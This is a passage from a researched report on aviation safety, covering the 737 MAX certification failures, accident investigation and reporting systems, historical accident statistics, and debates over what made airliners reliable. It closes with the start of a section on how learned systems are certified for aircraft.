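Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots moving from the NG. The FAA worried that many small differences between the two models might together require more training, but in January 2016 it accepted Boeing's reply that FAA guidance did not require anyone to assess them together. Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the NG, but some were new pilots, and the MAX was the first 737 at airlines such as Air Canada.

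The guidance on when a design needs a new certificate focuses on large structural changes and does not count new software or changes to the crew's role. But a new certificate would not have guaranteed finding the fault. The A330 was certified as a new type, and its angle-of-attack flaw went unnoticed for about 15 years, until Qantas Flight 72.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate approval work to qualified people outside the agency. In 1980, FAA staff told the National Academies committee they feared their supervisors would not support them if they went beyond the letter of the rules. By the time of the MAX, the FAA let Boeing run a unit of its own employees who checked designs on the agency's behalf. The unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers.

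At first the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, and it later delegated more. It initially kept the review of safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated that too. The unit's delegates were supposed to try to resolve concerns within Boeing before taking them to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegates who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

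The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several occasions when Boeing staff knew something important about MCAS that the FAA did not.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, and found the result catastrophic | Four delegates knew of the test; the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA |
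| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS as part of an existing trim system, to avoid extra cost, certification work and training | A delegate agreed to the plan; the committee had no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
| 2015–2016 | Delegates questioned the reliance on one sensor and the effect of repeated activation | The delegate who raised concerns in 2016 did not pass them on |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger low-speed version; hours later Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA approved the removal without knowing about the redesign |

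The committee could not establish whether the redesign and the removal from the manual were coordinated. Either way, neither the FAA board that assessed training needs nor pilots had full information about MCAS. Boeing also knowingly delivered aircraft without a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors, although the alert was part of the approved design.

### Did the design meet the rules?

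Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed on one important point, finding that they had followed the rules then in force when they decided which regulations applied to the MAX and that it did not need a new type certificate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the regulatory system was flawed. Its report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, is harsher than the technical review and accuses the FAA of regulatory capture, but it accepts that not every failure to inform the agency broke a rule.

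The defence is less convincing about the work Boeing did under those rules. Boeing had chosen to follow an industry standard for developing complex systems, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found many instances in which it did not meet the standard's objectives. Contrary to company instructions, Boeing's engineers relied on pilots to deal with MCAS faults without first trying to remove the hazard by design. The review team also questioned whether the aircraft met several regulations, including those on stalls and the flight manual, and asked the FAA to check.

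However, compliance alone would probably not have prevented the accidents, because the four-second assumption came from FAA guidance. The team believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The team had the benefit of hindsight, but Boeing's delegates had asked about the single sensor and repeated activation before the MAX was certified.

### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and must check assumptions about pilot behaviour before it delegates the safety assessment of a critical feature.

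The FAA has put several of the reforms into practice. It began approving individual delegates in 2022. In 2024 it required aircraft manufacturers to have a safety management system, a formal programme for finding and reducing hazards, and gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply. It also revised section 25.1309 in 2024, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review had requested. The review had objected that manufacturers could still rely on "geriatric guidance" although an advisory group had recommended changes in 2001.

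Other changes have been slower or less complete. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegates' unit but that managers could still retaliate against its members, for example through their pay. The Act also required modern crew alerting for new certificates issued after December 2022, but Congress later exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which the FAA had not yet certified. In return, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings. By 2025 the FAA had not issued a final revision of the changed-product rule, which has matching versions in other countries.

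## How does an incident lead to changes across the fleet?

After an incident, investigators work out what happened and recommend changes, and a regulator decides which of them to make compulsory. Much of the information now comes from flights that landed safely. Under this system, the 737 MAX kept flying for four and a half months after the Lion Air crash with little more than a warning to pilots. The A320s recalled in November 2025 could not carry passengers again until airlines had changed a computer or its software, although the fault had killed nobody.

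### Investigators and regulators

Airliners carry two recorders built to survive a crash. One stores measurements such as speed, height and the position of the controls, and the other records voices and sounds in the cockpit. The Army helicopter that collided with a jet near Washington in January 2025 also had a voice recorder. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), told a congressional committee what that recorder added to the tower's account. The controller told the helicopter's crew that the jet was "circling" to another runway, but the crew never received that word. About 17 seconds before the collision he told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". From the controller's words alone, the crew would seem to have ignored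 a clear instruction.

ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, sets the international rules for accident investigations. The sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, according to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative with advisers, and a country that lost citizens may send an expert. Including the country of design is useful because its regulator usually has to order any change. Investigators should produce a preliminary report, which they may keep confidential, within 30 days, and ideally a public final report within a year.

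Annex 13 does not stop prosecutors from running their own cases. Courts convicted the captains in the Habsheim and November Oscar cases. A pilot who expects a trial has a reason to tell investigators as little as possible.

Accident investigators can recommend changes but can't order them. Six weeks after the Washington collision, the NTSB (2025) urged the FAA to close part of a helicopter route while jets were using certain runways. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The FAA took that part of the route off its charts three days later, and the NTSB recorded the response as exceeding what it had asked for. The NTSB publishes the status of each recommendation, so the public can see when a regulator ignores one, but this pressure doesn't always make regulators act. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane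 and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations, including one on ADS-B In, among the factors that contributed to the collision.

A manufacturer that finds a fault usually sends airlines a service bulletin recommending a fix. A regulator can make the fix mandatory by issuing an airworthiness directive, and an airline that misses the deadline is not allowed to fly the aircraft. The difference mattered at Nagoya, where China Airlines had put off a software change that Airbus recommended but regulators had not yet required.

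The directive the FAA published for the A320 fault in January 2026 is typical. It lists the aircraft (every A319 and A320, and 15 variants of the A321) and describes the event that prompted it. It requires airlines to replace or modify each affected computer, and forbids them from later installing the faulty type on certain aircraft. The FAA had already issued the order in emergency form, so it invited comments only afterwards. EASA (2026) later replaced its own emergency order with one that clarified the requirements and allowed other ways of meeting them.

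### Learning from flights that landed

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop. Everyone aboard died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it had no way to pass the details to other pilots.

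The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it, because the FAA accepted that pilots would not confide in the agency that punishes them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. Anyone in aviation can send a report. An analyst reads it, removes anything that could identify the sender and, if a hazard needs attention, alerts people who can fix it. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. NASA says no reporter's identity has ever been exposed.

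The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. These numbers do not measure how often incidents happen, because people choose what to report.

Routine flight data fills some of the gaps in crew reports. Airlines copy the recordings from ordinary flights, and software searches them for departures from set limits, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. This catches events that the crew didn't notice or chose not to report. The data shows what the aircraft did but seldom why, so airlines also run their own confidential reporting programmes, in which crews can explain why.

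Around 2008 the FAA and the airlines began pooling both kinds of information. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) says that by then the pool covered operators responsible for 99 per cent of American airline flying. The pooled data showed, for example, that terrain warnings were sounding when aircraft were in no danger, and that pilots were starting to disregard them. Analysts identified what set off the false alarms, and the number of nuisance alerts reported fell after the industry made two changes. The industry did not have to wait for an accident to find the problem, and a single airline would have struggled to see the pattern.

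### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years, and the FAA, NASA, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 to pursue it. Membership is voluntary, but each organisation sends someone senior enough to make commitments on its behalf, and the other members expect it to carry out whatever the team agrees.

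AeroSafety World (2007) describes the method, in an article by an FAA analyst who took part. The team began with accidents in which a crew flew an airworthy aircraft into the ground:

1. Analysts took ten well-documented crashes, laid out the chain of events in each, and listed everything that went wrong, including problems the original investigators had not named.
2. They proposed 106 remedies and scored how well each would have worked.
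3. A separate group asked whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable and acceptable to the public, and whether it could be in place soon without lengthy rule-making.
4. Eight projects survived, each with a named organisation, a date and a cost.

Other groups repeated this for landing accidents and loss of control. A permanent group then ranked the projects, weighting each past accident by its severity.

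Severity is measured in full planeloads of people killed. On this scale Eastern 401, which killed 101 of 176 people, would count as 0.57, and Asiana 214, which killed three of 307, as 0.01. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) gives a total of 13.9 planeloads for 65 accidents at U.S. airlines over those years.

The FAA says fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. It credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The team's permanent group estimated that the projects had removed 73 per cent of the risk by 2007, which would account for most of the fall. But the group reached that figure by judging how much each project would have reduced the chance of each past accident, so the figure is the team's opinion of its own work. The credit is also hard to divide. Terrain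 warning equipment, for example, was a new technology, a legal requirement and one of the team's projects.

Airline travel was also getting safer worldwide. Figures from the Flight Safety Foundation put the risk of death per boarding at one in 750,000 for 1978–1987, one in 1.3 million for the next decade and one in 2.7 million for 1998–2007. The risk was already falling by 40 or 50 per cent per decade before the team existed. If American airlines had only kept pace with the world, their risk would have halved. It fell to about a sixth, roughly two-thirds lower than if they had kept pace. Some of that extra fall was probably luck, since the goal was set after an unusually bad run. The comparison is rough, because the worldwide figures include deliberate acts and other countries adopted some of the team's projects.

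Crews' flying had also begun to improve earlier. Baker, Qiang and colleagues examined 558 mishaps at American airlines and found that the share involving pilot error fell from 42 per cent in 1983–87 to 25 per cent in 1998–2002, when the team's first projects were just starting. The team probably deserves substantial credit for the fall after 1998, but nobody can say that it produced the 83 per cent.

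### How long repairs take

The table measures from the earliest dated event to the first binding order to change the equipment.

| Weakness | Earliest dated event | Binding order | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320 flight-control computer | 30 October 2025 | 28 November 2025 | 29 days |
| Pitot-tube icing, A330 and A340 | 1 June 2009 | August 2009 | 3 months |
| MCAS, 737 MAX | 28 October 2018 | November 2020 | About 2 years |
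| Radio altimeter and autothrottle, 737 | 25 February 2009 | By 2014 | Up to 5 years |
| TCAS reversal logic | 31 January 2001 | 16 December 2011 | Nearly 11 years |

Two of the intervals are too short, because pitot icing and faulty 737 altimeters had caused problems for crews before the accidents used here as starting dates. The TCAS row starts with the near collision off Japan, and EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists the reversal logic as a contributing factor in that incident. The row also ends early, because the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) gave existing aircraft until December 2015 to comply.

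As with the A320 and TCAS, the speed of a repair depends less on the number of deaths than on whether a safe replacement already exists and whether one company controls the design. The quickest repair followed 22 minor injuries, and the slowest came after 71 people died at Überlingen. A different make of probe was available for the A330. The MAX had no earlier software to go back to, so the FAA kept it grounded while Boeing rewrote MCAS. Grounding protects passengers however long the repair takes.

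Regulators can also act before they know the cause. EASA ordered airlines to replace the A330's probes while the flight recorders from Air France 447 were still on the seabed, where they stayed for almost two years. Acting on weak evidence is easy to justify when the change is cheap and reversible. Ordering new software is riskier because an update can introduce a fault, as happened on the A320 with an update meant to make the aircraft safer.

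### Warnings that nobody acted on

Pilot reports and radar data had recorded the danger at Washington for years. Between February 2020 and October 2024, airline pilots filed 85 reports about close calls with helicopters near the airport. Radar data from 2018 onwards included 348 occasions when a helicopter on one of the two main routes and an airliner came within 500 feet of each other. An FAA program for identifying risky encounters produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classed none as a near mid-air collision. Homendy said the reviewers looked mostly at whether anyone had broken a rule.

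The airport's controllers had identified the danger years before the 2025 collision. In 2013 a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet close to where the collision later happened, and a working group of controllers proposed moving or abolishing that stretch of the helicopter route. They repeated the proposal in later years and recalled getting no explanation of why their managers did not adopt it. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but it refused because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement". The FAA removed that section of the route about 12 years after the first proposal, six weeks after the collision killed 67 people.

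The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Airliners and helicopters in the area passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. All of these encounters before January 2025 ended safely, which could be mistaken for evidence that the arrangement worked. Controllers also heard so many conflict alerts that any one alert was little evidence of danger. Researchers estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts are nuisance alerts.

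In *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022) argue that counting incidents predicts accidents fairly well in moderately safe industries, where incidents and accidents involve the same factors. They think it works much less well in airline flying, where the remaining accidents tend to grow out of normal operations. The Washington collision supports their doubts about counting, because nobody knew how to interpret the incident counts there. But the 2013 near miss involved the same factors as the collision, including the location, and the people who studied that one event drew the right conclusion.

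Accident data could not have helped, because American airlines had no mid-air collisions from 2000 to 2022. The team's chart for those years has 14 categories, and mid-air collision is not one of them.

Near misses are also hard to recognise. Downer, reviewing Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* for the London School of Economics, points out that a controller who almost confuses two flight numbers may come close to causing a disaster without knowing it or leaving any trace.

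### What keeps people reporting

People will report their own mistakes only if they believe they won't lose their licence for it. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport with no control tower, and reported it. They spoke freely, and the FAA learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, leaving only the taxiway lit. It could then fix the lights before another crew made the same mistake. The FAA protects crews who report honest mistakes, but still takes legal action over reckless or deliberate violations.

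It also helps that Airbus and Boeing build most large airliners. A report from one A320 operator concerns thousands of identical aircraft, and one company employs the people who can change the design.

Airlines also have a commercial reason to cooperate, since a crash frightens passengers away from all of them. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team estimated that accident risk cost U.S. airlines an average of $90 per flight and that its plan would reduce this to $32. The plan would cost $540 million in total and save more than $670 million a year. Members of the team can speak openly because nobody may share another member's data without permission. The incentive to cooperate is weaker when one party pays for a change and another benefits. The team also left out expensive remedies that would add little safety.

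The Army had neither the habit nor the same incentive. It took no part in the data pool, had no robust reporting system, and did not collect flight data from its helicopters in bulk. The NTSB has since asked it to find out what stops its pilots from reporting. Other helicopter operators were also largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision alerts in airliners' cockpits. One changed its procedures when it found out, but the FAA had no established process for telling the rest.

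## What made airliners so reliable?

A jet airliner is now about 300 times less likely to have a fatal accident on any given flight than it was in 1959. Since then, investigators and manufacturers have fixed one fault after another, but engines, training, airports and airlines' finances have also improved. Researchers disagree about which changes mattered most and whether anyone could repeat the achievement with a different technology.

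### The record

Jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969, according to Boeing data cited by the Flight Safety Foundation. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 31 fatal accidents in the ten years to 2025. Its regional tables imply about 285 million departures over that period, or one fatal accident per roughly 9 million departures. The rate was 60 per cent lower than in the previous decade.

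Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured deaths per passenger boarding instead. MIT News' *Study* reports their figures, which, unlike Boeing's, include deaths from deliberate attacks.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
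| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times, in half a decade |

The risk fell by about 7 per cent a year, which halves it every decade, but single years can still be bad. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, twice the five-year average. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), most died on 12 June, when an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing all but one of the 242 people aboard. Boeing and Airbus both leave this crash out of their rates because investigators have not yet classified its cause.

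Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) sorts jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average for each.

| Generation | Examples | New equipment | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comet, Trident, 707 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2 | Early 737s, DC-10, Concorde | More integrated autopilot and autothrottle | 1.11 | About 2008 |
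| 3 | Later 737s including the MAX, 757, MD-11 | Electronic displays, flight management systems, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | A320, A330, 777, 787 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

The lowest rate, 0.04 per million flights, is based on very few accidents. Generation 4 jets made about 21 million flights in 2025, so they probably made around 150 million over the decade. At that rate they would have had six accidents, and the Air India crash would be the seventh.

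### Downer's explanation

The sociologist John Downer thinks this record should puzzle people more than it does. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues as follows:

1. A critical system on an airliner must fail less than once in a billion hours, and no test can run long enough to show that.
2. Engineers therefore test the parts and combine the results in a calculation. But a test resembles real flying only in the ways its designers thought of. To check that an engine can swallow birds, testers fire freshly killed ones into it from a cannon, because thawed birds have lost moisture. Experts still dispute the right species, number and speed.
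3. Small mismatches of this kind do little harm in most engineering. At one in a billion they matter, because the calculation has to be almost perfectly complete.
4. Designers face the same limit, since they cannot remove a weakness they don't know about. New airliners should therefore be unreliable as well as unpredictable.
5. Yet airliners turn out to be about as reliable as the calculations say. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for years, so the service record can confirm it.
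6. Something other than the calculations must explain this. In practice, Downer argues, regulators look at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume that the new aircraft will do about as well.
7. The earlier aircraft became reliable because engineers studied their failures. The loss of two Comets in the 1950s, for example, taught them that square window corners concentrate stress. Most such lessons are very specific, so they stay useful only while designs stay much the same.

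Downer calls the reluctance to change "design stability" and borrows the term "recursive practice" for the learning. He says that these two practices, together with long service experience, taught the industry how to build one kind of aircraft reliably but did not produce a general method. Anyone with a fundamentally different design "would have to start almost from the beginning".

His criticism is aimed mainly at nuclear power. About 400 reactors were operating in 2011, in many different designs. He calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would have logged only about a tenth of the hours needed to confirm their regulator's reliability target.

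Boeing's accident data allow a rough check of the fifth step. Boeing attributes five of the 31 fatal accidents to component failure, two of them in engines. The five include the Ethiopian 737 MAX crash but not the Lion Air one, which Boeing evidently classifies as loss of control, although MCAS brought down both aircraft. Adding Lion Air makes six. If flights averaged 2.4 hours, as they did in 2025, the fleet flew about 670 million hours in the decade, which gives one such accident per 110 million hours. The British reasoning behind the one-in-a-billion standard allowed one per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, so the fleet did about ten times better. Downer's premise holds for the fleet as a whole, though not for every type in it.

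### Concorde

Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner whose makers abandoned design stability. It cruised at 1,354 mph, more than twice the speed of any airliner flying today, and needed an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that drooped for landing. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed after takeoff from Paris, killing all 109 people aboard and four on the ground. Downer says the fleet had made only about 50,000 flights by its retirement in 2003, compared with 232 million by the Boeing 737 over the same 27 years. He concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it.

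Both of Downer's flight counts look wrong. The AirSafe Journal gives Concorde 12.5 fatal events per million flights, which implies about 80,000 flights. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Aérospatiale / BAC Concorde 101 F-BTSC, Tuesday 25 July 2000* gives 4,873 flights for the aircraft that crashed, and fourteen aircraft with the same history would have made 68,000. Boeing's figures imply that 737 models before the MAX had made about 280 million flights by the end of 2025, about half of them by the 737 NG, which entered service only in the late 1990s. The true 737 figure for Downer's 27 years is probably closer to half of his.

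The corrections leave Concorde with a rate of 12 to 15 fatal accidents per million flights, still far above other jets. But that rate rests on one crash in 80,000 flights, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3 and 70 per million. An aircraft with the ordinary generation 2 rate of 1.11 would have had about an 8 per cent chance of at least one fatal accident in as many flights. Concorde was probably less safe than its contemporaries, but nobody can say by how much. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144, which Downer also cites, made only 55 passenger flights and crashed twice, but neither crash was on a passenger flight. One was at an air show and the other was on a test flight.

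Concorde was short of service experience, but it also lacked some of the separation between systems that protects ordinary jets from a single failure. The cause of the Paris crash fits this second explanation too. In a preliminary recommendation from August 2000, included in the BEA's *Recommendations* (2022), French investigators reported that a tyre had burst during the takeoff run, probably after hitting a piece of metal, and that the burst had damaged the aircraft's structure and systems. Downer himself notes that Concorde's engines shared housings, which the rules forbid on other airliners, and that this contributed to the accident.

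### Fail-safe design

R. W. Howard, an engineer who had worked on the reliability of autoland in 1960, called fail-safety the most important of all the disciplines involved in air safety in *Planning for super safety* (2000). Fail-safety is the principle that no single failure may be catastrophic. Howard argued that without it, even the latest technology could not deliver the safety levels of the time.

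Howard's explanation avoids part of Downer's problem. An engineer who gives an aircraft a second hydraulic system does not have to know why the first might fail, only what could disable both.

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands, lost an 18-foot section of its cabin roof and walls at 24,000 feet. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains that its designers had divided the skin into 10-inch panels bounded by straps that were supposed to stop a tear, and had allowed for a 40-inch crack across two panels. But salt water had crept between the metal sheets and corroded them, which put more stress on the rivets and started fatigue cracks, and the straps did not contain the tear. This fail-safe feature failed because it depended on a mistaken belief about how cracks grow. The pilots still had control and landed the plane, but one person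 died, a flight attendant swept out by the decompression.

Howard also claimed that every modern accident comes from fail-safe protection that broke down or was missing, or from an extremely unlikely coincidence. That is too broad to test, since it is hard to imagine an accident that would contradict it. His earlier observation, from 1992, is more useful. He wrote that the fatal accident rate of large jets had been almost flat for more than 15 years, and he doubted that normal evolution would lower it much further. In the table of deaths per boarding, the smallest improvement from one decade to the next is also between 1978–1987 and 1988–1997.

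The plateau is also hard for Downer's theory to explain, because the industry kept its designs stable and gathered experience throughout. He can answer that the theory concerns mechanical failure, which caused only a small share of accidents by then, but that narrows what it explains. In the latest decade of Boeing's data, about five in six fatal accidents were something other than component failures, mostly losses of control, runway accidents, collisions and encounters with weather or birds. Howard thought the worst remaining gap was that cockpit crews had too little protection against their own mistakes.

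### Process, engines, terrain warnings and crews

Airliner reliability depends partly on disciplined manufacturing, as a lapse in January 2024 showed. A panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside it were empty. Downer writes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that someone had apparently left out the bolts. This worried him more than a subtle failure would have, because checking bolts is the easy part of reliability. In his view, rules and inspections remove the ordinary mistakes, and learning from failure removes the obscure ones.

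Rules also leave companies much discretion. Downer points out that a regulator can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but cannot define perfectly what counts as light. The 737 MAX's certification depended on such judgements. Outsourcing can weaken discipline too. The University of Maryland's *Lessons from Boeing’s 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026) describes research that found Boeing's heavy outsourcing on the 787 strained its control over quality.

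Engines now account for very few deaths, and for only two of the 31 fatal accidents in Boeing's latest decade of data. Their past contribution to safety is harder to judge, because Boeing's and Airbus's statistics start with jets and so leave out what airlines gained by giving up piston engines. The effect of terrain warnings is clearer. Airbus finds 87 per cent fewer fatal crashes into terrain per flight in generation 3 jets than in generation 2, and only one of the 31 accidents in Boeing's data was a crash into terrain.

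Accident rates measure the aircraft and its crew together, which complicates all of these explanations. Barnett told Bloomberg that when something frightening happens, pilots generally know what to do "and bring the plane back safely". The crews of Aloha 243 and Qantas 72 did so, as did the Lion Air crew on the day before the first MAX crash. Equipment failed dangerously on all three flights, but none of them appears in the statistics as an airliner lost with its passengers. The machinery alone is therefore less reliable than the record suggests. Barnett credits a mixture of collision avoidance systems, training and the work of agencies such as the FAA and NTSB, but his paper with Reig Torra measures the trend without testing its causes.

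### How much did automation contribute?

Airbus's aircraft generations differ mainly in their automation, so the table above appears to show its benefits. Besides the drop in terrain crashes, Airbus reports 91 per cent fewer fatal losses of control per flight in generation 4 than in generation 3, which it attributes to envelope protection. Both are kinds of accident the equipment is meant to prevent. But Airbus has an interest in the result, since its own aircraft make 79 per cent of generation 4 flights.

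Generations 1 and 2 flew mostly in decades with poorer airports, training and air traffic control, so we can learn little about automation from their rates. Generations 3 and 4 can be compared over the same ten years, when their rates were 0.14 and 0.04, but several differences besides automation could explain that gap.

Older aircraft often end up carrying cargo. All three fatal accidents counted in Airbus's 2025 rate involved generation 3 jets. Two were cargo aircraft more than 30 years old, one of which lost an engine from its wing on takeoff. The third was the regional jet that collided with a helicopter over Washington, which envelope protection would not have prevented.

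Where an aircraft flies matters even more. Barnett and Reig Torra divided countries into three groups by safety record, and passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in 2018–2022 as those in the best. In Boeing's figures for the latest decade, airlines from western and central Africa lost 11.6 jets per million departures, and North American ones lost 0.19. Suppose that two generations of aircraft were equally safe, with 0.05 fatal accidents per million flights in the safest countries and 36.5 times as many in the most dangerous. If the older generation made 5 per cent of its flights in dangerous countries and the newer one 1 per cent, their overall rates would be 0.14 and 0.07, and the older aircraft would look twice as dangerous despite being equally safe.

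The A320 family and the 737 NG make a fairer comparison. They do the same work for similar airlines, and both have flight management systems, terrain warnings and TCAS, but only the A320 has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection.

| Aircraft | Airbus's generation | Hull losses with deaths, per million departures | All hull losses, per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
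| 737 NG | 3 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| A320 family, earlier models | 4 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 737 MAX | 3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

These are Boeing's figures for each type's whole career, and a hull loss is an aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair. The figures for the A320 and the 737 NG are almost the same. The comparison is slightly unfair to the A320, which entered service about ten years earlier and whose total includes the accidents at Habsheim, Bangalore and Strasbourg. Envelope protection has probably saved some aircraft, but most of the gap between generations 3 and 4 seems to come from comparing newer aircraft with older ones. The equipment that both types share may well have done more for safety than envelope protection, but this comparison cannot measure its effect.

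### Fly-by-wire and composites

If Downer is right, a radical change to the standard airliner should cause deaths. The industry has made two large changes since the 1980s. It adopted fly-by-wire, and it began building wings and fuselages from composites (fibres set in resin) instead of aluminium. Sampson (2026) says in *The debrief* that the Boeing 787 pioneered the large-scale use of composites. Neither change has had a safety record like Concorde's.

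Downer replies that neither was really untried. Both promised airlines large savings in weight and fuel, yet manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. The air force, which accepts more risk, had in effect tested them first. "Decades" overstates the wait for fly-by-wire, since the F-16 first flew only 14 years before the A320 entered service. Concorde, which Downer uses as a warning, was the first fly-by-wire airliner to carry passengers, so it also supplied some of the experience behind fly-by-wire's later success.

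Downer's treatment of composites is weaker. He acknowledges Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi's finding that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as a radical innovation. He answers that engineers' opinions should not settle the matter, and that their alarm shows how cautious the industry is. That may be so, but the argument risks becoming circular. If changes are classed as small or radical by how well they turn out, no case can count against the theory. Downer would need a way to measure novelty before the results are known. He returns to both composites and Concorde in a chapter of his book *Rational Accidents* (2024).

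The 787's early crisis came from its batteries, not its composite structure. Regulators grounded all 50 aircraft that airlines had received, Assembly Magazine reported, but nobody died. The 787 had no fatal accident until the Air India crash. Investigators had still not settled the cause of that crash when Airbus published its analysis in February 2026.

The 737 MAX's record is harder to explain by the amount of change. The MAX differed far less from the 737 NG than the A320 did from earlier airliners, yet its rate of fatal hull losses is more than three times the NG's. That rate rests on only two crashes, but both had the same cause. The sensors involved had long been used on the NG, but without MCAS acting on their readings.

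## How are learned systems being approved for aircraft?

Engineers could check each system described so far against behaviour that people had specified. Learned systems get their behaviour from training instead, and in late 2026 European and American regulators were still working out how to check them. The learned systems closest to approval suggest altitudes or point out traffic to a pilot. None appears to be certified for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

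### Why the existing rules fit badly

Most learned systems proposed for aircraft are neural networks. A network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs match a large set of examples.

Design assurance depends on tracing every line of code back to a requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that training breaks this traceability. The lowest level of a learned system's design is thousands of weights, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

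Testers also lose one of their main measures of thoroughness, the share of a program's decision logic that their tests exercise. A network has hardly any written decisions to count, and every input exercises every unit to some degree. One test case can therefore score 100 per cent coverage, as *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, which want these systems approved.

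A high average score on test data does not fill the gap. Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train software that spots traffic, according to a conference report by Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*. Suppose the company had kept all 17,000 for testing and the software had passed every one. By the 3/r rule, that would support a claim of at most about one miss in 5,700 encounters. If low sun combined with wet snow made the software miss traffic, and that combination arose once in 50,000 encounters, there would be a 71 per cent chance that the tests never included it. Counting video frames as separate tests overstates the evidence, because a million frames from 1,000 approaches are much closer to 1,000 tests than to a million.

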